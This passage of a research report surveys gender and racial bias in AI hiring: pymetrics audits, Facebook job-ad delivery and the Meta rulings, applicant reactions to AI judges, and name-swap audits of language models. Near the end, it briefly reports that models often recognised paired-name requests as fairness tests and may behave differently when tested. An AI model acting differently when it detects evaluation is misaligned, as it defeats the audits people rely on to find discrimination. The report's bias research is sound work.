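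Suppose, for example, that 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for warehouse jobs, and the same numbers apply for finance jobs. A model recommends 60% of the women and 40% of the men for the warehouse jobs, and the reverse for finance. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.67. Across both jobs, the model recommends 50% of the women and 50% of the men, so the pooled ratio is 1.

Bana, who co-wrote the paper, gave a similar warehouse-and-finance example in an interview with Dunham (2026), *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, and called it "roughly the pattern we found". The example slightly oversimplifies the result, because Black applicants were still almost six percentage points behind white applicants in the pooled data. Averaging had shrunk the gaps but not cancelled them out. Stanford HAI's summary, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*,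 also misstates a result when it reports that 26% of Black applicants applied to positions with an adverse impact on them. In the paper, 26% is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to such positions, and the share of applicants is 31%.

The same check is more reassuring for gender. The nearly equal averages could have hidden large effects in opposite directions, but examining each position separately would have exposed many of them. The check found such effects in 18 positions, and women were disadvantaged in 17 of them. Auditors who pool positions cannot offer this reassurance, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that official guidance on New York City's hiring-audit law appears to permit pooling.

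The result is limited because about 52% of applicants had no recorded gender, and the researchers tested only positions where enough people had given theirs. The four-fifths rule also allows moderate gaps, so a model that recommended 50% of women and 60% of men would pass with a ratio of 0.83. The records end with the recommendation, so they do not show whom employers hired or how well anyone would have done the job.

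It is also unclear from the results why the gender gaps were so small. The company tried to remove group differences from each model before a client used it, and outside researchers paid by the company found that it had done so for the seven models they inspected. But the company took the same precaution for race, and racial gaps still appeared in real use. Perhaps women and men played the games in similar ways. Résumés contain much more information about gender than games do, so the finding may not apply to tools that read résumés.

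Another problem arises when many employers buy from the same company. Pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them whenever that person applied to another client. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Bommasani and colleagues compared this with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, where rejections across firms looked independent. They also estimated that a person would need to apply for 25 positions to have a 99.9% chance of at least one recommendation, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. They did not break these figures down by gender, but a woman whom a model underrates would face the same difficulty, because she could get nearly the same judgement when she applied elsewhere.

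### Who sees the advertisement

The campaign group Global Witness studied the stage before anyone applies for a job. It bought Facebook advertisements for real vacancies copied from the job site Indeed, used neutral wording and pictures, and let Facebook's software determine who saw the advertisements.

In Global Witness's British test, 96% of the people who saw an advertisement for a mechanic were men, and 95% of those who saw one for a nursery nurse were women, according to Turner's *Facebook Accused of Sexism With Targeted Job Ads*. Global Witness found similar patterns in the Netherlands, France, Ireland, India and South Africa, according to a CNN story carried by the American broadcaster KVIA. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that, across the countries tested, men made up 90.9% of the audience for jobs such as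 mechanic, and women 78.6% of the audience for jobs such as preschool teacher.

If a job ad reaches more men than women, that does not by itself prove that the platform treated them differently. More men may have been online that week, other advertisers may have been paying more to reach women, or men may have been more likely to click or to have the qualifications. Researchers have found ways to rule out some of these explanations.

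For *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), Lambrecht and Tucker ran an advertisement promoting careers in science and technology in 191 countries, aimed equally at women and men. More men saw it, even though women who saw it were more likely to click, because advertisers compete to reach young women, which makes women more expensive to reach. This price difference can produce such a gap without any stereotype about science. For example, suppose showing an advertisement to 1,000 men costs £4 and showing it to 1,000 women costs £5. An employer who spends £50 on each group will reach 12,500 men and 10,000 women, and software that selects the cheapest views will widen the gap.

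In *Discrimination through Optimization*, also published in 2019, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues ran several job advertisements on Facebook at the same time, with the same intended audience, and compared who saw each one. Advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, and those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female. Price cannot explain the difference, because the same people were online for both and the same rival advertisers were bidding for them, so it had to come from the advertisements themselves.

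The skew could still have come from users, if men clicked on the lumber jobs and the software reacted. To test this, Ali and colleagues made some pictures almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank space but a program could still read the image. Facebook's software still delivered stereotypically male pictures to more men and stereotypically female ones to more women. Users could not have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so the platform must have predicted their interest from the content.

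*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) tested whether differences in qualifications explain why some job advertisements reach fewer women. A platform might offer this defence for an advertisement for mechanics, since few women are trained for the job. The researchers paired jobs that require much the same qualifications but employ different proportions of women. One pair advertised for delivery drivers at Domino's, where most drivers are men, and at Instacart, a grocery service with more female drivers. On Facebook, the Instacart advertisement reached a larger share of women, which qualifications could not explain because anyone qualified for one job was qualified for the other. The researchers found no such difference on LinkedIn, which suggests that a platform can deliver job advertisements without this skew.

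The way platforms sell advertising can turn a modest difference between men's and women's predicted interest into an almost complete separation in who sees an advertisement. Advertisers compete for each space on a user's screen, and the platform multiplies the price offered per click by the chance that the user will click. Suppose an employer offers €1 per click, and the software predicts that 3% of men and 1% of women will click on an advertisement for a mechanic. Showing it to a man is worth 3 cents to the platform, and showing it to a woman is worth 1 cent. If a rival advertisement is worth 2 cents for either of them, the platform shows the mechanic's job to every man and no women, even though women were predicted to be a third as likely as men to click.

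These experiments measure who saw an advertisement, not how many women would have applied or been hired. A qualified mechanic who did not see the advertisement may hear of the vacancy elsewhere, so the harm is greatest where employers rely on one platform to fill a job.

### The Dutch and French rulings on Meta

Two women's rights groups, Bureau Clara Wichmann in the Netherlands and the Fondation des Femmes in France, based complaints against Facebook's owner, Meta, on Global Witness's results. Equality bodies in both countries ruled against the company in 2025.

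The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled first, on 18 February. The complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, summarise its reasoning. The Institute held that showing people job advertisements is a service, and Dutch law forbids discrimination in offering services. It found that Global Witness's tests were enough to establish a presumption of indirect discrimination, and that Meta had failed to rebut it. It also held that Meta has a duty of care to monitor whether its software promotes stereotypes and to take measures to neutralise them.

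Shifting the burden of proof mattered because the complainants had only the audience figures and could not inspect Meta's software. According to MediaLaws, Meta acknowledged that a user's gender could be one of the inputs and did not refute the claim that this could promote stereotyping. The complainants also alleged age discrimination, but the Institute did not uphold that claim.

The French Défenseur des Droits found on 10 October that Facebook's system for showing job ads "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender", as quoted in Human Resources Director's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. The regulator classed this as indirect discrimination, though the wording sounds closer to direct discrimination. The distinction would depend on how the software uses the gender field. If it predicts clicks from past behaviour and women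 happen to have clicked on different things, the discrimination is indirect, because a neutral rule has an unequal effect. If changing only a user's recorded gender changes which jobs appear, the discrimination is direct. Meta could run that test on its own software, as journalists did in Rotterdam.

Meta rejected the French ruling in early November, as Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reported. In the Dutch case, it had argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026). Facebook's general defence, given in response to Global Witness in Britain, is that its system tries to show people the advertisements that will interest them most. That aim is reasonable for advertising shoes, but in job advertising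 it makes a woman's chance of learning about a vacancy depend on what the software predicts will interest someone with her profile.

Facebook has also pointed to its restrictions on advertisers. After American civil rights groups sued, it stopped letting employers choose an audience by age, gender or postcode, and it later extended this rule to Canada and the EU. The rule prevents employers from deliberately excluding women, but it does not address these cases, in which the advertiser specified no gender and the platform's software produced the skew.

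Neither equality body could force Meta to change. The Dutch Institute's opinions are not legally binding, and Reuters describes the French measures as recommendations. The French body gave Meta three months to act. In an October 2026 interview with Anadolu Ajansı, Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, called the Dutch ruling a precedent but described no change in how Facebook delivers job advertisements.

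### Whether women apply when AI will judge them

Software may also help women if human recruiters treat them worse. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci tested this in two field experiments on recruitment in the technology industry, which employs mostly men. In the first, they told some jobseekers that AI would assess their applications and others that a person would. According to the summary of their results in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026), the prospect of AI assessment could more than double the share of women among the top applicants, largely because women believed that AI would be more objective and less prejudiced than a person.

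The figure describes the top of the applicant pool, where a few more strong candidates can change the proportions a great deal, so it does not mean that twice as many women applied. The result also reflects what women expected of AI, and that expectation could be wrong, as it would have been for a woman who trusted Amazon's ranker.

Irlenbusch and colleagues got the opposite result in an online experiment with 1,191 people in Britain, about half of them women. Participants, in groups of four, did timed sums and then wrote a short application about their motivation, strategy and performance. Those who applied for the "job" won £16 if their application ranked first and nothing otherwise, while those who stayed out received £4. Someone who cared only about average winnings would therefore apply if they thought they had more than a one-in-four chance of coming first.

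Each participant made this choice four times, once for each way of judging the applications. The AI was GPT-4o, a 2024 language model from OpenAI. The human judges were 600 other participants, whose pay depended on how well their top-ranked candidate had done the sums.

| Who judged the application | Women who applied | Men who applied |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 33.4% | 33.1% |
| A person who saw the AI's score | 31.0% | 32.4% |
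| The AI, after seeing a person's score | 29.8% | 31.0% |
| The AI alone | 28.8% | 30.0% |

In one study, application rates fell by 4.6 percentage points for women and 3.2 for men when AI alone would judge them. When a human was involved but the AI made the final decision, women still applied significantly less often than when a person alone judged them. Irlenbusch and colleagues conclude that AI deters women more than men, and that adding a human does not fully solve the problem. Telling the judges each candidate's gender made no difference to who applied.

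The evidence for a difference between women and men is weaker than the evidence for the decline itself. The percentages work out to a net loss of about 27 female and 19 male applicants. The researchers also divided participants by whether they had earlier chosen to compete for a prize in the sums. The net loss was about 17 women and 17 men among those who had avoided competition, and about 10 women and 2 men among those who had competed. Nearly all of the gender difference therefore came from the competitive participants, and the decline among competitive women was not statistically significant in the researchers' own test.

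These figures don't fit well with the paper's claim that non-competitive women are the group AI is most likely to deter. When AI judged alone, 19.2% of them applied, compared with 15.8% of non-competitive men. The claim fits better with the results when a person judged with the AI's advice. Non-competitive men applied as often as without AI, while the rate for non-competitive women fell from 23.4% without AI to 20.0%, though this fall was only weakly significant.

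The researchers had every application judged, including those of people who chose not to apply, so they could see who would have done well. GPT-4o rated non-competitive women higher than any other group, yet these women underestimated their chances. Competitive men were overconfident, and when people judged the applications, the competitive men who applied had worse chances than those who did not. An employer who switched to AI could therefore miss applications from some of the candidates the AI would have rated most highly.

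The two studies may disagree because they put women in different situations. A woman applying for a technology job may have good reason to expect prejudice from a human recruiter, so a machine looks like an improvement. Participants in a short online game had less reason to expect sexism, and may have thought mainly about whether a program could understand what they had written. Because Avery and colleagues studied people seeking real jobs, their result is the better guide to technology recruitment. But real jobseekers may also react to what the use of AI suggests about the employer, as Irlenbusch and colleagues point out, and a field experiment cannot easily separate that reaction from their view of the AI.

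Other studies that Irlenbusch and colleagues review suggest that women's decisions to apply depend on what they know about the particular tool. Ip, and separately Awad and colleagues, studied applications for competitive quantitative jobs. Women were less likely to apply when they knew an algorithm might be biased, but the gender gap in applications disappeared when developers had corrected the algorithm for bias. If women do respond this way, a scandal like Amazon's could discourage them from applying even to employers whose tools are fair.

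### Algorithms compared with human recruiters

In Avery and colleagues' second experiment, evaluators who could see applicants' names scored women lower than men. When evaluators saw both the names and the AI's score, the gap closed. This directly supports the defence of hiring software, since the same kind of evaluator treated women better with an algorithm's help than without it.

The gap also disappeared when the researchers hid the names and gave no AI score. An employer who wants to stop recruiters from marking women down may therefore not need AI, at least for written applications that reveal little else about gender. AI has an advantage when there are too many applications for people to read, or when a recruiter will inevitably learn the applicant's gender.

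Pisanelli found that automated résumé screening could reduce the gender gap in shortlisting by 43 percentage points. A reduction that large is possible only if the human recruiters favoured men very heavily to begin with. The benefit of using software instead depends on how biased the recruiters are, so an employer whose recruiters already treat women fairly should not expect a similar reduction.

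The records from pymetrics contain no human decisions on the same applicants, so they can't show whether women would have fared better or worse with recruiters in the 17 positions where they were disadvantaged. Avery and colleagues estimated that their tool would have had to be substantially biased against women to leave the pool of top applicants less diverse than it was without AI. That supports using a tool with modest flaws where human bias is strong, but not using one that the employer has never checked. The insiders' account of Amazon suggests that a bias can go unnoticed for a year or so even inside the company that built the tool.

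Li, Raymond and Bergman proposed a way to keep a screening program from repeating past choices. In *Hiring as Exploration*, they address the feedback problem in ordinary trained models, which favour the kinds of people the employer already knows and so produce no evidence about the rest. Their program adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + bonus for how little the employer knows about similar applicants

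Suppose one applicant has a 30% predicted chance of success, based on 1,000 similar people, and another has a 27% chance, based on ten. An ordinary model selects the first for an interview. If the new program adds a bonus of 1 point to the first applicant's score and 8 points to the second's, it selects the second, because 35 is more than 31. If people like the second applicant then do badly in interviews, their predicted chance falls and so does the bonus. If they do well, the employer has found good candidates it used to overlook.

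Li and colleagues tested this on past applications for professional jobs at a large American company. Applicants chosen by their program were more likely to be hired after an interview than those chosen by the company's recruiters, and more of them were Black or Hispanic. An ordinary trained model also improved the hiring rate but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did. The same approach should help women in occupations where an employer has interviewed few of them, although the paper's main findings concern race. The test was also a simulation. The company knew the outcome only for people it had interviewed, so the researchers had to estimate how everyone else would have done. Their measure of success, being hired, was also still a decision by the company's own staff.

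## Name-swap experiments on language models

In name-swap experiments, researchers submit the same application to a language model under a woman's name and a man's name. This directly tests whether a particular woman would have done better under a man's name, which hiring records of how women and men fared can't show. Most experiments on recent models find a slight preference for women, but its size, and occasionally its direction, depends on how the researchers ask the question.

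### From employers to language models

Researchers developed name-swap experiments to study people. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported sending invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, some under names common among white Americans and others under names common among Black Americans. Résumés with white names got 50% more callbacks, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* by Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026). Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later ran the much larger experiment on American firms mentioned in the previous section. White names again got more callbacks, by 1.6 percentage points according to Gao and colleagues, or 2.1 according to *Before a Human Reads the Name* by Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026).

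A first name may suggest class or age as well as gender. But *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), which compares the 76 first names in the larger experiment, found that race and sex explained nearly all the variation in how often firms responded to each name. Employers apparently reacted to the group a name suggested rather than to anything peculiar to the name.

Researchers can give a language model the same résumé under two different names and attribute any systematic difference in its output to the name, because the model processes each request separately. Tests of employers have to vary the résumés or compare averages across many firms, since a recruiter who received the same résumé twice under different names would notice.

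### One trial, step by step

Gao and colleagues copied the design of Kline, Rose and Walters as closely as they could. They took about 6,000 real entry-level job advertisements and invented candidates with a degree, a grade average and previous employers that suited the area and industry.

Suppose an insurer advertises for a claims assistant in Ohio. Gao and colleagues write one profile and make two copies, one for Emily Baker and one for Greg Baker. They send each copy to the model in a separate request. The request tells the model to act as a hiring manager and reply only "yes" to advance the candidate to a phone interview or "no" to reject. It then gives the firm, job title, location and date of the advertisement, followed by the profile. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's word choices, to zero and switched off the hidden reasoning that some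 models do before answering.

The callback gap is the difference between the rates at which men and women advance:

callback gap = (% of men's profiles answered "yes") − (% of women's profiles answered "yes")

A positive gap favours men. Suppose 1,000 pairs produce these answers:

| | Woman: yes | Woman: no |
|---|---|---|
| Man: yes | 880 | 36 |
| Man: no | 18 | 66 |

Across 1,000 pairs, the model advances 916 men and 898 women, a gap of 1.8 percentage points. Both candidates advance in 880 pairs and neither does in 66, so these pairs don't affect the gap. In the other 54 pairs, the model advances only the man in 36 and only the woman in 18, which gives a gap of (36 − 18) / 1,000.

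McNemar's test uses only those pairs. If gender made no difference, they should split about evenly, like tosses of a fair coin. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the man advances and *c* the number in which only the woman does. Then

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

A value above 3.84 would occur by luck less than 5% of the time. In the example it is 17² / 54, or about 5.4, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Adding 10,000 pairs with matching answers would shrink the gap to less than 0.2 points but leave the test result unchanged. The test therefore helps to establish whether there is a preference, but the gap is needed to judge how much it matters.

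### What thirteen models did

Gao and colleagues tested each of 13 models on 48,048 pairs of a man and a woman. The pairs came from 6,006 advertisements with four profiles each, and every profile appeared once with a pair of Black names and once with a pair of white names.

| Model | Released | Answered "yes" | Callback gap (men minus women) | Only the man advanced | Only the woman advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
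| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +1.92 | 1,750 | 827 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | 25% | −5.80 | 1,137 | 3,926 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | 57% | −1.85 | 597 | 1,484 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jul 2024 | 35% | −0.84 | 3,097 | 3,503 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Nov 2024 | 51% | −0.53 | 834 | 1,087 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Jun 2025 | 45% | −0.03 | 1,873 | 1,886 |
| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 45% | −0.68 | 1,681 | 2,008 |
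| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | 46% | −2.12 | 1,991 | 3,008 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | 46% | −0.41 | 819 | 1,016 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb 2026 | 49% | −0.63 | 1,200 | 1,502 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | 81% | +0.11 | 1,738 | 1,684 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Mar 2026 | 53% | −0.18 | 499 | 586 |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 65% | −0.67 | 1,208 | 1,531 |

(The paper dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, a year before Anthropic released it.)

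GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, was also the only one that clearly favoured men. Ten of the twelve later models favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points, and the other two, Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-5.4-mini, showed no gap. Gemma's gap, the smallest of the ten, is not statistically significant under a stricter threshold that accounts for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured white names, while the later models either favoured Black names or showed no clear racial preference.

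Seven of the ten gaps in women's favour are under one percentage point. If GLM-5.1 screened 1,000 women and 1,000 men with matching profiles, it would advance about seven more women than men. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which advanced roughly 28% of women and 22% of men. This gives men an impact ratio of about 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold.

A gap of a given size matters more to applicants when few of them are rejected. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced nine applicants in ten, so a gap of 1.92 percentage points hardly changed a woman's chance of advancing. But the model rejected about 10% of women and 8% of men, so a woman's risk of rejection was about a quarter higher than a man's.

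A model can give the man and the woman in a pair different answers even if it favors neither gender on average. Gemini-2.5-flash did so in 3,759 pairs, or nearly 8%, but these split almost evenly between favoring the man and favoring the woman. Some of those differences may be noise, since a model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) reports a Japanese experiment in which models received pairs of identical texts with the names removed, and about 17% of the pairs still received different scores. Other differences may reflect reactions to particular first names or surnames. In either case, an applicant can lose an interview for a reason unrelated to the job, even when the model treats women and men equally on average.

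### Choosing between two candidates

Some recruiters will ask a model to compare applicants instead of judging each one alone. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs from the same profession, one under a woman's name and one under a man's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. Rozado then swapped the names and repeated the question, collecting about 30,700 choices across 70 professions.

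The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 preferred women. A model that picked the same CV before and after the name swap would have chosen the woman once and the man once, so the excess comes from pairs in which a model chose the same gender both times. The share of pairs in which models chose the woman both times was about 14 percentage points higher than the share in which they chose the man both times. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and alternated which label stood for the woman, the preference disappeared, which confirms that it did not come from the CVs.

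The order of the two CVs had an even stronger effect. The models chose the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 leaned that way. Since women came first half the time, these results imply that a woman won about 70% of comparisons when she was listed first and 43% when she was listed second. A man listed first usually beat a woman listed second, despite the overall preference for women. An employer who always lists candidates alphabetically would regularly give this advantage to those whose names come early in the alphabet. A researcher who always listed the man first could wrongly conclude that the models favoured men.

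When Rozado had the models rate each of these CVs alone, from 1 to 10, the preference almost disappeared. Women scored higher by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and the difference was not statistically significant for any single model.

Forcing a model to choose between candidates can turn a slight preference into a large gap. Suppose a model would give two CVs an 8 each if it rated them separately. If it has to pick one, even a faint preference for women can decide the choice, and it can do so in every close comparison. The 56.9% figure is therefore weak evidence about a system that scores thousands of applicants one by one. It is more relevant to an employer who asks a model to choose between two similar finalists, though that employer could let the model declare a tie, which Rozado's prompts did not invite.

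### Scoring applicants one at a time

VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) describes a larger test of scoring by Jiafu An and colleagues. They generated about 361,000 résumés, assigned work experience, education, skills and names at random, and asked five models to score each résumé out of 100. With so many randomized résumés, those with women's names and those with men's names have nearly the same qualifications on average, so, as with matched pairs, a difference in their average scores must come from the names.

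All five models gave women higher scores. The researchers report detailed figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with white men:

| Candidate | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| Black women | +0.379 |
| White women | +0.223 |
| Black men | −0.303 |

On average, women scored about 0.45 points higher than men. But the gap was 0.68 points among Black applicants and 0.22 among white applicants, so the average gap describes neither group well. Most of the models also scored Black men lower than white men.

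Even half a point out of 100 matters for applicants near a cut-off. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would pass. Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than white men, white women 1.4 points more likely and Black men 1.4 points less likely.

In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used real applications rather than invented résumés. The applications were for teaching jobs in a Texas school district and were obtained through a public records request. The researchers kept the 801 applicants who had supplied both a résumé and video answers to interview questions, and transcribed the videos. They made eight versions of each application, one for a woman and one for a man in each of four racial groups, by changing the name, title, pronouns and college. They also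 removed details that could contradict the assigned identity, such as a mention of a husband. Each model summarized each candidate and then gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

The models rated the women's versions moderately higher. In the study's supplemental material, which covers 11 models, the resulting differences in hiring rates were a few percentage points, and were largest when the employer set the highest threshold for hiring. GPT-3.5 still rated the women's versions higher each time the researchers repeated the test, whether they reworded the prompts, removed the interview transcripts, or replaced the real district's name with that of a mostly white district in West Virginia.

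Hoffstedde and colleagues tested whether this preference appears outside English-language hiring. They converted 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format and wrote the prompts in Japanese. Each résumé appeared under 12 women's and 12 men's names, all with the surname Sato and a first name whose final sound and final character strongly indicate gender in Japan. Five models scored the candidates from 1 to 10. Résumés with women's names scored 0.162 points higher on average. They also scored higher for fit with Japanese workplace culture, although men hold nearly nine in ten management posts in Japan. The candidates' careers were still American, so the experiment tests the language and format of an application more than it tests Japanese hiring.

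### Text similarity and other signs of gender

An influential earlier experiment found the opposite bias. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) ranked résumés by the text-similarity method described at the start of this report. They used more than 500 résumés and 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. The ranking significantly favoured women's names in only 11.1% of tests and favoured men's names more often.

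That result is compatible with the later ones, because similarity ranking compares a résumé with the job description without asking the model to judge the candidate. The name shifts the numbers that represent the résumé, moving it slightly closer to the job description or further away. Wilson and Caliskan found that the length of a résumé and how common a name is in ordinary text also affected the ranking. If an employer uses such a program to cut a long list and then has a chatbot assess the remaining candidates, an applicant could face a bias towards men first and a bias towards women afterwards.

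Results also depend on how gender is signaled. When Rozado added a line stating each candidate's gender, the share of women chosen rose from 56.9% to 58.9%. Listing pronouns helped the candidate who listed them, whether a woman or a man. A study that gives pronouns to only one candidate would therefore mix the effect of gender with the effect of listing pronouns.

Keita and colleagues separated two kinds of cue that often occur together. They added details suggesting a woman or a man to 2,484 anonymous résumés. One version might introduce Mrs. Emily Walker, with the pronouns she/her, as "understanding" and a "people manager", and the other Mr. Ryan Allen, with he/him, as "technical" and a "technical lead". Both versions listed the same jobs, degrees and skills. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The men's versions received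 higher estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

To find the source of the gap, the researchers mixed the gender cues in 300 of the résumés, giving some women the wording usually given to men and some men the wording usually given to women. The total gap is the effect of the name, title and pronouns plus the effect of the wording. With DeepSeek as an ordinary recruiter, a man's name, title and pronouns added 1.47% and the male wording added 1.03%, for a total gap of 2.50%. With GPT-4o-mini in the same role, the wording added 1.03%, but the name, title and pronouns had no clear effect.

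Across four models and two roles, the male wording raised the estimate in all eight cases, while the male name line raised it in only four. A test that swaps names alone would have missed much of the gap. But the wording isn't a pure measure of gender bias, because "technical lead" may also suggest a better-paid job than "people manager". A language model generated those phrases, and the researchers did not check how people would interpret them.

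The direction of the bias also depends on what the user asks for. GPT-4o-mini favoured women for interviews in Gao and colleagues' test and men for pay in this one. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same split within one study. In *What's in a Name?* (2024), Salinas, Haim and Nyarko asked models for advice about a named person in situations such as buying a car, and found that the advice disadvantaged people with women's names.

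### One model, opposite results

Gao and colleagues' claim of a reversal between generations depends heavily on GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model in their test from 2023. Yet An and colleagues and Gaebler and colleagues both found that GPT-3.5 favoured women, and Hoffstedde and colleagues report that the JobFair study found it disadvantaged men in healthcare, finance and construction. According to *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, two even earlier audits of one version of the model also disagreed, with one finding extensive gender and racial bias in résumé screening and the other finding none.

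The results may differ partly because OpenAI repeatedly updated GPT-3.5 under the same name. Gaebler and colleagues used a version from January 2024, while Gao and colleagues give only a release date of May 2023. The tasks also differed. Gao and colleagues gave the model a job title with no description of the work and required a one-word answer. Gaebler and colleagues gave it a full job description and application and had it write an assessment before giving a rating. The written assessment can't account for the difference by itself, because women stayed ahead when the researchers removed that step.

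Comparisons between newer models are just as unstable. Gao and colleagues found no gender gap in Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small but clear preference for women in Llama 3.3 70B. The Japanese test found a clear preference for women in Gemini but not in Llama. An employer therefore can't pick the fairest model from a published ranking and expect it to stay the fairest with a different prompt, language or set of jobs.

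Longer and more realistic prompts can widen the gaps between groups. Keita and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and Marks in which models favoured women and Black candidates by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates when the prompt included realistic context. Most of the gaps from Gao and colleagues' short prompt were far smaller.

The results agree better on a narrower claim, that chatbots released since 2024 rarely favour men on average when researchers ask them whether to advance a candidate or how good the candidate is. Whether older chatbots favoured men is much less certain.

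### Does post-training explain the preference for women?

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' post-training first left the male preference in place, then overcorrected it and finally brought it close to zero. OpenAI's smaller models fit this account, moving from 1.92 points in favour of men to 1.85 in favour of women and then to no gap. Gaebler and colleagues also propose post-training as the cause, but as a hypothesis. Neither study compared a model before and after post-training.

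GPT-3.5-turbo had also been through post-training, so the presence or absence of that stage cannot explain why it differed from later models. Either the post-training changed or the cause lies elsewhere, for instance in newer training text. Another possible cause is strictness, meaning how few applicants a model advanced. The only model that favoured men advanced 91% of applicants, while the model that favoured women most advanced 25%. Thirteen models are too few to separate the effect of strictness from that of model age.

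Studies that compare models before and after post-training provide better evidence, and the section on how models learn described two that disagree about the size of the effect. Wang and colleagues call their comparison the first causal evidence that post-training drives these effects in hiring. But Bone and colleagues also followed one family of models, OLMo, through each stage, and found that the advantage for women existed before post-training and barely changed. They estimated it at 0.026 for the base model and 0.024 for the finished one.

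The result is more striking when compared with that of Gadhia and colleagues, who found that post-training about tripled the odds that OLMo 3 would portray a worker as a woman. If both results hold, developers can change how a model portrays workers without changing whom it would hire. Bone and colleagues caution against inferring much from a single model, and post-training may well have a larger effect in others. Post-training is a plausible cause of part of the preference, but it does not yet explain why the preference varies so much between models.

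### Could the tests have detected bias?

A finding of no gap is informative only if the test would have detected one, and *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) points out that few audits check this. The paper first confirmed that the three models it audited could tell strong candidates from weak ones, then tried to provoke bias by making the candidates weaker, loosening the prompt and adding language about cultural fit. Gender and race effects stayed very small throughout, which is more convincing than a single null result.

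Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked the method itself more thoroughly. They gave five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the same hiring, lending and medical triage profiles in three formats. The models rated each profile from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, and ranked four candidates with ties allowed. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found no difference by gender or race in any format.

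They then planted differences of known size in the ranking data to test their analysis. It estimated a planted difference of 0.50 rank positions as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not reliably distinguish a difference of 0.10 from zero. The yes-or-no hiring test was more sensitive and could detect a gap of about half a percentage point between Black and white names. The comparison of women and men used twice as many profiles, so it should have detected a gap as large as GPT-4o-mini's in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

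However, the hiring test used only 12 basic profiles. A name can change a decision only when the candidate is borderline. If a model would advance seven of the profiles and reject the other five under any name, the test will show no gap however many names the researchers try. Gao and colleagues used thousands of profiles and job postings, which gave names many more chances to change a decision.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found a much smaller effect of position than Rozado did. The first-listed candidate gained about 0.11 places in a ranking of four. Their candidates differed in quality, which leaves less room for the order to affect the ranking. When the four candidates had identical applications, the models ranked them as equal every time. This supports the suspicion that some of the gap in two-way choices arises because the models have to choose one candidate.

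Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models their earlier requests and asked what each had been for. When a request had contained identical applications under different names, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, but they almost never did so for single applications. Experiments that show one profile at a time therefore seem less prone to this problem, although a model's description of a request is only weak evidence of what influenced its answer.

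In one part of the same study, the schedule for assigning names accidentally gave Black candidates weaker applications than white ones, which produced an apparent penalty of 0.32 rating points. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the penalty shrank to 0.01. The error would have been hard to notice in a study that published only its averages.

### What changing a name leaves out

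Like the two-copy test of Rotterdam's model, a name-swap experiment mainly detects direct discrimination. If a model marks down career breaks, Emily and Greg lose the same number of points and the callback gap stays at zero, even though real applicants with career breaks may more often be women.

In an earlier version of *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of gender from real job applications, but a program could still infer applicants' gender from what remained. A system that deletes names before scoring would therefore pass any name-swap test but could still treat women differently.

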